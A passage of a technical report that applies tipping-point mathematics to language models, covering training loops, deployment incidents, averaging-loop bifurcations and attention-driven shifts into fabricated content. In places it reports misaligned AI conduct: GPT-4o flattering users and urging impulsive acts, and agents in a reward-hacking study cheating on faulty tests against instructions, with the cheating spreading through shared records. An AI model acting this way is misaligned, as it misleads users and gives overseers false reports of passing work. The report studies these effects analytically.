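The prime means rate of change, and the small number ε makes y change slowly. An analyst can then study x alone, y alone or both together. For a language model, x is the text and y is the weights.

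If the training examples come from a fixed dataset, g doesn't depend on x. The weights affect the generated text but aren't affected by it, so they can be treated as set from outside the generation loop, and the history of training matters only through the weights it produced. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) makes the same point about n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it: after fitting, the original text matters only through the fitted probabilities and the starting context. In reinforcement learning, however, the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated ones more likely. The generated text then helps determine the weights, so g depends on x as well.

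With a fixed dataset, an invented example shows how one event can belong to both types of tipping. Let w be the position of the weights along the one direction that matters, and suppose that it moves in an untilted double well, with valleys at w = −1 and w = 1. Let x be the tone of the text, polite near −1 and hostile near 1. The tone has a double well of its own, and its tilt depends on the weights:

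h = 0.2 + 0.3w.

The developer keeps the data mix, learning rate and batch size constant. If the batch noise has strength D = 0.025, Kramers' formula gives an average wait of about 98,000 units of time before the weights leave the left valley. In a training run of 10,000 units, they have about a one in ten chance of leaving. Suppose they do leave, cross the hilltop at w = 0 and settle near w = 1. This is N-tipping in the training loop, because no parameter of the loop has changed and the left valley is still there.

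Meanwhile, a tester keeps one long conversation going. After each update, the newest checkpoint continues it by greedy decoding until the tone settles. At w = −1 the tilt is −0.1 and the tone is polite. The tone is still polite when the weights cross their hilltop, because the tilt there is only 0.2. At w = 0.62 the tilt reaches 0.385, the polite valley disappears in a fold, and the text turns hostile. This is B-tipping in the generation loop, because the tilt, a parameter of that loop, passed its critical value and the sampler added no randomness.

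The types can also be reversed. Suppose the developer slowly changes the data mix until the left valley of the weights vanishes and the training loop undergoes B-tipping. If the weights affect the tone less strongly, the tilt of the tone's landscape may rise only to 0.3. The polite valley survives, and under greedy decoding the text stays in it. With sampling noise of D = 0.005, the text leaves after an average of 1,300 units, as the ball did at this tilt. The generation loop then undergoes N-tipping over a barrier that the change in weights has lowered.

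Random exits from metastable states occur in training at constant settings, at least in small networks. One network in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) stayed in such a state for about 5,500 passes through its data and then left abruptly.

In the invented example, one conversation continues across checkpoints, but testers usually give every checkpoint the same fresh prompts, so no text carries over from one set of weights to the next. Testers can still find that an attractor has vanished, though no text was following it at the time. They can't detect hysteresis in the text this way, because the old weights with the old prompt will give the old range of answers. To look for hysteresis in the training loop, an experimenter has to reverse the data mix and continue training. Reloading an old checkpoint doesn't test for it, because that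 restores the state itself and would undo any kind of tipping.

### Sudden changes in deployed models

Several companies have published accounts of abrupt changes in their services. These accounts do not use the tipping scheme, so the classifications that follow are not the companies' own.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began the rollout on a Thursday and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

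For the service, this was a discrete replacement of weights, with no slow drift beforehand. The sycophancy appeared with one set of weights and largely went away with another. Some of the service's state may have added to it, since OpenAI saw cases in which a user's stored memories increased the sycophancy, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

A threshold could still have existed in the training loop. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Sycophancy may jump when user ratings count for more than some critical amount, or the effects of the changes may add up gradually. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train models with intermediate weightings and measure sycophancy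 in each, but its checks before deployment did not include a specific test for it.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes a month of degraded answers from Claude in August and September 2025 to infrastructure faults alone. The earliest fault, on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long contexts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. This small change had a large effect, but the postmortem mentions no feedback that amplified it.

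The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one request had gone to a wrong server, later requests in the same exchange were likely to go there too. This is the closest thing to N-tipping in the account, because a chance assignment put a user into a bad condition that then persisted. But the condition persisted because of a routing rule, and nothing drove the user further into it, so the case lacks the amplifying feedback that Abrams and colleagues require.

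The other two faults affected the choice of tokens. One sometimes gave high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. The error was in the probabilities, not in the random draw from them. The other fault could remove the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which is how a system behaves when it has not tipped.

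**Claude Code, spring 2026.** Users of Anthropic's programming tool reported that it had become less intelligent, forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the product:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
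- On 26 March it introduced a bug that deleted earlier reasoning from the context. It fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. In a later test, this lowered one evaluation score by 3%, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

The bug looks the most like a tipping point, although the model had not lost a stable mode of behaviour and no random fluctuation had pushed it out of one. The program was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it kept doing so at every turn until the session ended. The threshold was sharp, and steady activity did not restore normal behaviour once a session had crossed it. But programmers had written that threshold into the software, and the fault then kept erasing part of the state.

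The three changes affected different users at different times, and Anthropic says together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Someone who saw only the complaints might have suspected a noisy system close to a threshold.

**The goblins, 2025–2026.** OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a slower change that fits the idea of a service with its own state much better. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and it kept rising in later versions. The company traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A reward meant to encourage the nerdy style had favoured answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

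The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI attributes this partly to a feedback loop in which the reward made such words more common in the model's outputs, and some of those outputs were then used for further fine-tuning. The weights of one version thus helped to produce the training data for the next, so here the weights are no longer a parameter that someone sets entirely from outside.

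A minimal model of this loop is

gₙ₊₁ = agₙ + r,

where gₙ is the rate of goblin mentions in version n, a is the factor by which recycled outputs carry the habit over, and r is the push from the reward. If a is below 1, the rate levels off at r/(1 − a) and falls once the reward is gone. If a is above 1, the habit grows even without the reward, at least until something else limits it. Moving a slowly past 1 would therefore be a bifurcation of the service.

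OpenAI's account does not give a value for a, and the release history does not show whether it exceeded 1. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. However, its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. The company then removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. If the habit fades in later versions, the filter alone could explain it, even if the loop would otherwise have sustained itself.

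## Thresholds in the text-generation loop when a parameter changes

To demonstrate a bifurcation in a language model, a researcher must find an attractor, follow it as a parameter changes, and show that it vanishes or loses stability. This is hard in ordinary generation because the context keeps growing and sampling adds noise. The best evidence comes from a modified loop that avoids both problems. Jones ran released models in this loop with fixed weights and found folds described by the same mathematics as the fold in the double well.

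### A model that reads an average of its next tokens

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the small model that Jones studied most closely, has 151,936 tokens with 896 numbers each. Jones's program fed back the average of all the embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, instead of the embedding of one chosen token. If "it" has a probability of 0.6 and "there" has 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "it" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "there". The input is always the same prompt followed by the latest average, which replaces the previous one, so the context does not grow.

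One step of the loop is

F(x) = Eᵀ softmax(z(x)/T).

The state x is the average embedding the model has just read, z(x) is the vector of scores for the next token, and T is the temperature. E is the matrix of all token embeddings, and multiplying by Eᵀ gives their weighted average. The loop is deterministic, so changing the temperature changes a parameter without adding noise.

The other parameter, the steering strength α, scales a fixed vector that the program adds to the model's internal state at a middle layer. Jones built the vector by subtracting the average internal state for eight neutral sentences from the average for eight philosophical ones. At α = 0.07, the added vector is 7% as long as a typical internal state.

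The derivative of F determines whether a small disturbance of x grows or fades in one step:

DF = (1/T) · Σ · J.

J is the response of the network's final internal state to a small change in x. Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the next-token probabilities. It is large when tokens with very different embeddings share the probability, and close to zero when one token has nearly all of it. This form holds for models that use the same embeddings for input and output, and a similar one holds for other models.

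To see the effect of temperature, suppose two tokens have scores that differ by 1 and embeddings one unit apart. The factor Σ/T is then p(1 − p)/T, where p is the probability of the leading token, and it equals 0.0005 at T = 0.1, 0.20 at T = 1 and 0.02 at T = 10. Disturbances grow most easily at intermediate temperatures, because the leading token has nearly all the probability at low temperature and 1/T is small at high temperature. In four long sweeps without steering, Jones found chaos (irregular motion in which tiny differences grow exponentially) only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9.

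Steering mainly changes which tokens compete. In the small model's chaotic runs, the conversion from internal state to next average amplified disturbances about 13 times more per step than in nearly unsteered runs at the same temperature, while the network's own response hardly differed. Random vectors of the same length also produced chaos, so the steering direction did not need to be meaningful.

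### What a fold does to the text

At T = 0.767 and α just below 0.0628, the loop can settle into a stable two-step cycle, alternating between two averages. Their most probable tokens are "is" and "it", so the loop outputs "is it is it" indefinitely. As α rises, an unstable two-step cycle approaches the stable one, just as the hilltop approached the valley floor in the double well. The two cycles meet and disappear at α = 0.06279827.

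Close to the fold, the position u along one critical direction describes the motion. Every two steps it changes according to

u → u + aε + bu²,

where ε is the distance of α beyond the fold. Jones computed a = −4.834 and b = −25.43 from the network's own derivatives, without fitting them to the loop's behaviour. For negative ε the equation has two resting points, one stable and one unstable. For positive ε it has none, but u still changes very little near zero, so the state crawls through the place where the cycle used to be. At 0.0001 beyond the fold, a crossing took 14 double steps. At 0.000003 beyond it, a crossing took 144, and the equation had given exactly these two numbers.

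The same coefficients describe critical slowing down before the fold. When the parameter is 0.0001 short of the fold, a small deviation from the cycle shrinks by about 22% every double step. When it is 0.00001 short, the deviation shrinks by only 7%.

Jones then tested the method on four new folds, setting every forecast before running the loop. The measured crossing times came within one count of the forecast in 42 of 48 cases, with 24 of 24 in the first round and 18 of 24 in the second. All six misses were at one fold of a six-step cycle, where the crossings were 3.1 to 5.2% shorter than forecast. These counts use a smooth approximation for both rounds, but the main forecast in the first round came from repeating the equation step by step, and it held in 23 of 24 cases. Jones made the smooth approximation the main forecast for the second round because it had held in all 24.

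Just beyond the fold, the loop writes "is it" dozens of times, briefly moves to other words, and returns to "is it". The ball in the double well, by contrast, jumped to a distant state and stayed there. At some values of α the pattern repeats exactly. At α = 0.0644 the loop repeats a 14-token text with four "is it" pairs, and at α = 0.0633, closer to the fold, it repeats a 20-token text with seven. The runs of "is it" lengthen without limit towards the fold, so their share of the text falls continuously from 100% as α moves past it. Someone who measured only that share would see a gradual decline, although an attractor had disappeared. This resembles what Thompson and Sieber call an explosive bifurcation, in which the attractor suddenly becomes larger but still includes the old attractor's location.

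### Different texts under the same settings

Hysteresis requires two attractors at the same parameter values, and the loop has them. Jones divided a region of temperature and steering strength into 49,152 cells and ran the loop in each cell from several starting states. Some sweeps started each cell from the final state of the previous one, as a slow parameter change would. In 9,675 cells, about a fifth, the loop could settle into either of two families of text, one built on "is" and the other on "The" after a blank line.

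For one pair of settings, a computer-assisted proof that strictly bounds every rounding error shows that a stable two-step cycle, "is it", coexists with a stable three-step cycle, "The existence" after a blank line. The model's weights, prompt, steering and temperature are the same for both, so the starting state alone determines which text appears.

The text also doesn't always show how the state is changing. Near T = 0.70, two stable six-step cycles coexist over a narrow range of α, and one of them vanishes in a fold at α = 0.072992. Both cycles produce the same six tokens, so a reader would not notice if the state moved from the vanished cycle to the surviving one. In another scan, 65 of 182 chaotic settings produced text that repeated exactly for 2,000 steps, while the underlying probabilities never repeated.

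The type of attractor also determines how much tiny disturbances matter, such as rounding differences caused by how the hardware groups requests. When Jones changed only this grouping, the text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops, which amplify the rounding error, but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones, which damp it. This contrast depends on high-precision arithmetic. In bfloat16, a low-precision format common in practice, almost all runs separated within one or two steps, including periodic ones.

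### Does this carry over to sampled text?

Jones states that ordinary sampled generation with a growing context is a different system, and does not claim that it is chaotic in the same sense. The difference can be large. In an experiment with sampling, the program fed back the average of randomly drawn tokens instead of the exact average. At the smallest distance from the fold, the slow passage had lasted a mean of 120 steps with the exact average, but it lasted only 7.8 steps with 8 draws per step and 10.5 with 64. Averaging 64 draws cuts the random error to an eighth of that of a single draw, yet the slow passage was still more than nine-tenths shorter. With one draw per step, as in ordinary generation, such passages became rare.

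The "is it" cycle may not exist in ordinary text, because it depends on mixing competing continuations, such as "it" and "there". When Jones replaced the average with the single most probable token, the cycle did not appear at any steering strength tested. A fold of this cycle is therefore evidence about models that take averages as input, as some recent reasoning methods do, and only suggests what might happen in other models.

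Jones also looked for an effect on ordinary sampled answers, using 4,000 multiplication problems and Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower on prompts that produced chaos in the averaging loop, but the gap vanished after correction for problem difficulty.

None of these experiments changed the model's weights. But the steering push has the same effect as adding a constant vector to one layer's output, and fine-tuning could learn such a vector. Raising α is therefore equivalent to moving the weights of a model extended to include such a vector along a straight line. Real fine-tuning moves many weights in many directions, and these results don't show whether it crosses a fold.

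Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, changed the temperature in ordinary sampled generation. They collected 12,000 continuations from 11 models and sorted them into mostly repetitive and mostly varied text. In every model, varied text became the majority at a temperature between 0.425 and 0.562. At T = 1, its share averaged 93%.

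Steepness alone does not show a bifurcation. For Llama-3.1-70B, Johnson and colleagues also found an internal quantity that tracks repetition, and they proposed an equation for it with a cubic term, like the pull in the double well. Two valleys would require that term or a similar one. When they fitted equations to the data, however, a straight line predicted the next value about as well as a curve. Adding the value from one step earlier improved the predictions by a median of 4.6%. The fits are therefore evidence that the process has memory, but they don't show that an attractor vanished.

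### Thresholds in two simpler loops

Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, reduced a loop that feeds back averages to just two competing tokens. Let u run from −1, when the mixture is all second token, to 1, when it is all first token. Each step gives

u → tanh((b + Lu)/2).

L measures how differently the two tokens affect what comes next, and b is a preference that both share. With b = 0, an even mixture is stable if L is below 2. Above 2 it is unstable, and whichever token starts with a small majority becomes dominant, reaching about 98% of the mixture at L = 4.

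With b = 0, this is a safe bifurcation, because the two lopsided states grow out of the even one without a jump. Changing b instead can produce a fold. At L = 4, the equation has a stable state that favours the second token, and this state vanishes when b rises to about 1.07. So b acts like the tilt in the double well.

In runs with Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, Backour found that L was mostly above 2 and b was much smaller. The experiment mixed the two tokens' scores outside the network to isolate the effect of the softmax, so it did not test how the full network processes a mixture. L and b also changed as the text developed, whereas a bifurcation diagram holds them fixed.

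Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, studied small networks that repeatedly apply the same layers to one internal state. Kim trained them to decide whether a number h is positive or negative and to remember the decision after h is gone. In some networks, raising h eliminates the stable state for the wrong decision through a fold bifurcation. The theory predicts that the time the internal state takes to pass through this region when h is just beyond the fold, multiplied by the recovery rate when h is the same distance before the fold, equals π. The product averaged 3.146 across seven networks.

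Kim also trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All ten reached perfect accuracy, but only five had a fold. In one of the others, the old state became unstable and the network began to oscillate. Another kept both states over the whole tested range of h, and three did not have two stable states to begin with. These networks are tiny and were trained on a single task, but the results suggest that models with equal scores may respond quite differently when a parameter changes, so performance is a poor basis for inferring a threshold.

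### Output that tips within a reply

In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2025) derived a formula for abrupt changes partway through a reply. They based it on *attention*, the operation a language model uses to weigh earlier tokens when it computes the next one. They reduced the model to a single attention unit, assumed greedy decoding, and represented each type of content by one vector.

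At each step, the unit takes the dot product of the latest token's vector with the vector of every token so far, including the latest. A dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so it is large for long vectors that point the same way. The softmax turns these products into weights, and the weighted average of those vectors is the *context vector*. The next output is the type of content whose vector has the largest dot product with the context vector.

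Let B stand for good content and D for bad content. As the model writes more B, the context vector moves towards B. If B·D is larger than B·B, a context vector close to B favours D, and the good text eventually brings about its own end. With the attention scale set to 1, the number of B tokens before the tip is

n* = Σ exp(P·B) P·(B − D) / [exp(B·B) B·(D − B)],

rounded up. The sum runs over the tokens P that were in the context before the first B.

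Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, worked through an example based on *Mata v. Avianca*, a US case in which lawyers filed a brief citing six court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. A stands for undisputed facts, B for valid legal reasoning, C for an unsettled legal question and D for fabricated law. They assigned these vectors for illustration and did not measure them in a real model:

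A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0), C = (−0.2, −0.2), D = (0.9, 0.5).

The third entry of every vector is zero and does not matter. The lawyer's prompt is ACCA. These are the dot products with the context vector at the decisive steps; C never comes close to winning:

| Token to be written | Context so far | A | B | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ACCA | 0.133 | 0.112 | −0.002 | A |
| 6 | ACCAA | 0.159 | 0.158 | 0.045 | A |
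| 7 | ACCAAA | 0.175 | 0.187 | 0.075 | B |
| 12 | ACCAAA and five B | 0.262 | 0.453 | 0.450 | B |
| 13 | ACCAAA and six B | 0.268 | 0.472 | 0.477 | D |

The formula explains why there are six B tokens. Each A in the context contributes 0.151 in favour of B over D, and each C contributes 0.102, so the four A's and two C's together give 0.810. Each B contributes 0.152 in favour of D, so it takes six B's to outweigh the A's and C's (0.810/0.152 ≈ 5.3).

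Restrepo and colleagues describe the unsettled question C as the main cause of instability, but this is inconsistent with their own numbers, in which each C favours valid reasoning over fabrication. If the lawyer leaves out both C's, the model writes only two B tokens before it turns to D. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) uses the same four vectors to show that this C delays the tip.

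Johnson and Huo also tested the formula on six real models with 124 to 410 million weights. They averaged the internal states for six phrases to get a vector for good content and did the same for bad content. For a prompt about the shape of the Earth, for example, "round" was good and "flat" was bad. They then predicted whether bad content would appear at once or after a delay. They set aside two of the 18 cases because they were close to the boundary, and the prediction was right in 15 of the remaining 16. In a separate check on all 18 cases, classifying content by its vectors gave the same result as classifying it by the meaning of whole sentences in 16 cases. Both disagreements involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", whose vector is close to that of "flat".

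These tests provide little evidence about long runs of good text that suddenly end, because in most cases the bad content came immediately. A rule that always predicts "immediately" gets 13 of 18 cases right, while Johnson and Huo report 16 of 18 for the formula. Their significance tests compare the results with coin-flipping. A predictor with the simple rule's 72% accuracy would get at least 16 of 18 right by chance about 9% of the time, even if the cases were independent. They are not fully independent, because the same prompts recur across models.

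Huo and Johnson later extended the theory to any number of layers, and they call the single-unit model a limiting case with "massive over-simplifications". In tests on seven models, the largest with 12 billion weights, the theory correctly classified 19 of 21 cases as immediate or delayed. They also stripped GPT-2 down to its attention layers and found that its output still tipped into repetition, though with different words.

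### Can the context act as a parameter?

A change within a greedy reply first appeared to be neither B-tipping nor N-tipping, and this still holds for the generation loop as a whole. The good text is a long stretch of the path to D, not an attractor. Johnson and Huo call it metastable, but it ends without any noise.

The case for B-tipping depends on splitting the context, as in Kuehn's slow-fast equations, into a fast state (the latest token) and a slow parameter (the tally of tokens in the context). In the legal example, suppose the tally stays fixed at four A's and two C's while the number of B's varies continuously. If the latest token is B, the next is also B as long as the tally of B's is below 5.3. If the latest token is D, the next is also D as long as the tally of B's is above 4.4, not counting the D itself. Between these values, either output sustains itself. At 5.3, the self-sustaining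 B output disappears.

This resembles B-tipping, although B ends at a tie between two scores instead of merging with an unstable state. The tally also differs from the slow, external parameter in B-tipping, because the model's own output changes it and a single token moves it by more than the distance between 4.4 and 5.3. B-tipping would be a better description if n* were in the hundreds, because each new token would then shift the balance only slightly.

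A change in the weights is a much clearer case, because training sets the vectors and they stay fixed during a reply. Suppose that fine-tuning slowly raises the first entry of D and leaves the other numbers in the legal example alone. Up to 0.8, B·D does not exceed B·B, and the model writes B forever. At 0.801 it tips after 656 B tokens, at 0.81 after 65, and at 0.9 after six. The attractor disappears at exactly 0.8, but replies of ordinary length are too short to show this. A tester who reads about 300 tokens per reply would first see D when the entry reaches about 0.802, and one who reads 30 tokens would first see it at about 0.821.

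## Switches caused by sampling noise when the weights are fixed

Suppose a model's weights are fixed, every user starts with an empty context, and each reply has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being hostile. A million replies will contain ten hostile ones on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or 99.995%. A user who gets such a reply, called a *rare sample*, sees what seems to be a changed model. But the next user's risk is still 1 in 100,000, because each reply is a separate draw from the same probabilities.

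In a *lasting switch*, the model samples an unlikely token that makes similar text more likely, and the conversation then stays hostile even if every later draw is ordinary. In an *outside shock*, the text that redirects the conversation comes from elsewhere, such as a document the user pastes in or a message from another program.

Of these events, only the lasting switch is strictly N-tipping, which requires that noise move the state into another basin while the parameters stay fixed. A rare sample does not change the state, because the next reply starts from a fresh context. An outside shock, such as a pasted document, can move the state into another basin, but sampling noise is not the cause, since the same document could redirect the conversation under greedy decoding. Feudel lists this shock-driven tipping separately.

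To count as noise-induced tipping, a lasting switch must also start from a settled conversation. If the text could still have gone either way, the unlikely token determined which basin the text entered rather than driving it out of one. Farid analyses one case as noise-driven escape, but the other studies discussed below do not classify their results this way, so those classifications are this report's.

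### A conversation with two states

Suppose that a conversation is in either a good or a bad state at each turn. From the good state it switches to the bad one with probability a = 0.001 per turn, and from the bad state it returns with probability b = 0.0001. The chance that a conversation that starts well will switch within 50 turns is

1 − (1 − a)⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

In the long run, switches in the two directions balance, and the conversation spends a share a/(a + b) of its turns in the bad state, which is 91%. The two figures are so far apart because the balance takes a long time to establish. After n turns, the probability of being in the bad state is

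[a/(a + b)] × [1 − (1 − a − b)ⁿ],

which reaches half its final value after about 630 turns. A tester who runs conversations of 50 turns would consider this model fairly safe, while an agent that works for 5,000 turns without a fresh start would almost certainly go through the bad state and probably still be in it.

Over the first 50 turns, about 2.5% of all turns are bad. If the bad turns were rare samples drawn independently at that rate, 72% of conversations would contain at least one. In the two-state model, fewer than 5% of conversations contain any, but nearly every turn after the switch is bad. A tester therefore can't tell from the average rate of bad turns whether a model has two states, and has to look at how the bad turns cluster.

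### Escape from a repetition loop

At low temperature, language models often get stuck repeating a phrase, and Farid measured how sampling gets them out. With greedy decoding for 320 tokens, the small models GPT-2 and Pythia-160M each ended in a loop for 37 of 40 prompts. The repeated passage was typically 22 or 23 tokens long. In one run with sampling at a temperature of 0.55, GPT-2 fell into two loops, one after the other, and left each after more than a hundred tokens. The weights and the temperature were constant, so this run fits the strict definition of N-tipping well.

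The barrier in this case is the gap Δ between the score of the token that continues the loop and the score of its closest competitor. By the softmax formula, the competitor is exp(−Δ/T) times as probable as the loop token. At low temperature, the chance of leaving during one cycle of the loop therefore approaches

m × exp(−Δ/T),

where Δ is the smallest gap in the cycle and m is the number of competing tokens that have this gap. The exponential is the one in Kramers' formula, with the temperature T in place of the noise strength D. The factor in front is different because a ball has to climb the hill through many small kicks, whereas a sampler can leave the loop in a single draw.

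Farid fitted the escape rates and recovered the measured gaps with a median error of about 6 or 7%. This agreement is expected because the law follows almost directly from the softmax. The growth of the barrier while the text is in the loop is more informative. In GPT-2, the median gap was 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At a temperature of 0.55, this growth reduces the competitor's probability from 52% of the loop token's to 0.14%. The longer text has been in a loop, the less likely it is to leave, unlike a ball in a fixed valley, whose chance of leaving stays the same.

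The growth levels off, so under plain sampling every loop ends eventually. A loop can still become permanent if the sampler discards unlikely tokens. With a gap of 3.63 to a single competitor and a temperature of 1, the loop token has a probability of 97%. A sampler that keeps the most probable tokens up to a total probability of 90% would keep only that token.

### Where conversations settle

The evidence is less direct for broader modes of conversation. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each response into 384 numbers representing its content and style. When two copies of the same model debated, their responses started in a region shared by all models and drifted towards one typical of that model. Measured in squared distance, the gap between each model's final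 responses and those of the nearest other model was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of its own.

Debates repeated with three random seeds ended in comparable regions, and so did debates in which neither side had a position to defend. The conversations thus seem to settle, but the experiment provides little evidence of switching, because each model had only one region and noise could not move it to another. When different models debated each other, their final responses were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. The partner's text, an outside influence on each model, caused this movement.

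An attractor should also survive small disturbances. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*. They had models paraphrase a text 15 times, each time from the previous version alone, and the versions soon alternated between two similar wordings. They measured this by comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier, on a scale where 1 means identical. For English sentences, the average similarity was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, whose cycle was relatively weak, and 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini.

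They then altered 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62, but the alternation continued. It also continued at higher temperatures, up to the point where the text became nonsense. In the standard procedure, however, the program drew ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable one. This removes much of the sampling noise, so the experiment doesn't show how long the alternation would last with one ordinary draw per round.

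Sampling can change where a text ends up. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, had GPT-4o-mini continue its own text for 30 steps, then repeated the run from the same start. In the main setting, about a third of these pairs of runs ended in different clusters of similar texts, even without any intervention. Some pairs may have separated before either text had settled, which would not be N-tipping.

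### Tokens that decide an answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, searched for *forking tokens*, single tokens that could begin a lasting switch, in GPT-3.5's answers to questions from seven standard tests. They generated one answer, then tried the likely alternative tokens at each position and let the model complete the answer many times from each. From these completions, they estimated the probability of every final answer at every position.

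In many cases these probabilities jumped at a single token. In one question about an actress, most continuations named the correct person, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, after which nearly all named Mia Sara. Some forking tokens were important words, such as the year in "the current year is 2021", which determines whether the model names Queen Elizabeth or King Charles as head of state. Others were punctuation marks or a choice between "that" and "who".

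However, the model jumped to the wrong name, Mia Sara, under greedy decoding, so sampling noise did not cause the error. A single token can therefore have lasting effects even when it is not randomly sampled.

Not every uncertain choice is a fork. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) criticises methods that look for forks wherever the model spreads its probability over several tokens, because they often pick out harmless alternatives such as "company" and "company's". It also completes the answer repeatedly from each alternative to see whether the choice matters. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) found that the most common forking tokens in mathematics problems were variables, digits and operators such as "=" and "−".

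If forks were escapes over a fixed barrier, higher temperatures should make them more common. *Blink of an eye* (2025) found no consistent relation across three models between temperature and the number or length of *critical windows*, short stretches of a response in which its eventual character is decided. One possible reason is that a lower temperature makes each change of direction sharper but less likely. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) nevertheless uses the double well as an analogy for how a model might slip from aligned into misaligned reasoning. The clusters it finds in a model's internal states do not by themselves show that a barrier separates them.

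### Text from outside

An outside shock can have a much larger effect than sampling noise. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests. Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time, compared with 94% for agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

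With one accepted cheat in the record, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9%. For GPT-5.6-terra the share was 58%, up from 17%, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. All agents of one type had the same weights, so training cannot explain the increases. An unlucky draw cannot explain them either, because most agents of both GPT models cheated when the record contained an accepted cheat.

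The effect also persisted beyond the original problem. When agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The effect therefore depended mostly on the context, as expected if the context is the state. In a separate experiment with large networks, where no record marked the cheat as accepted, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

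Kaplanski's experiments show that the effect of inserted text also depends on how long it remains in the context. With about 40 tokens of inserted text, roughly half of the runs ended in a different cluster from their paired runs without the insertion, but a third would have done so anyway. Most runs did not stay away from their original cluster when the program kept only the most recent part of the conversation, whereas long insertions usually had a lasting effect when it kept the whole history.

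If a team of agents is treated as one system, cheating by one agent is a fluctuation within that system. If one agent cheated by chance and others copied it until cheating became the norm, the team would have undergone N-tipping. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but Vaid had planted the first cheater. In smaller teams, agents started cheating without a planted cheater, but 33% of them cheated in the first round, which is far too many for a rare fluctuation. Vaid traced most of this cheating to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests.

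### Temperature as noise and as a parameter

In the double well, D changes only the strength of the kicks, while the valleys stay where they are. If temperature worked the same way, it would be easy to predict its effect on the two-state conversation. The probabilities a = 0.001 and b = 0.0001 at T = 1 correspond to barriers of 6.9 and 9.2, because exp(−6.9) is about 0.001 and exp(−9.2) about 0.0001. If these barriers stayed fixed, the temperature would have the following effects:

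| Temperature | Switch to bad, per turn | Switch within 50 turns | Long-run bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.00005 | 0.3% | 96% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 4.9% | 91% |
| 1.3 | 0.0049 | 22% | 85% |

Cooling makes the switch rarer but the long-run outcome worse, because it makes the return even rarer.

In a language model, though, changing the temperature can also change the barriers. The sampler draws from the softmax probabilities rather than adding noise to a separate deterministic rule, so temperature affects both which text is typical and how much the draws scatter around it. Temperature is purely a parameter only in a loop without random draws, such as Jones's.

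Backour's two-token equation can be extended to show both effects. Suppose that the next token is one of two, and that the model favours whichever has been more common recently. Let u be the recent majority, from −1 to 1, and let the next token have an average value of

tanh(Lu/2T),

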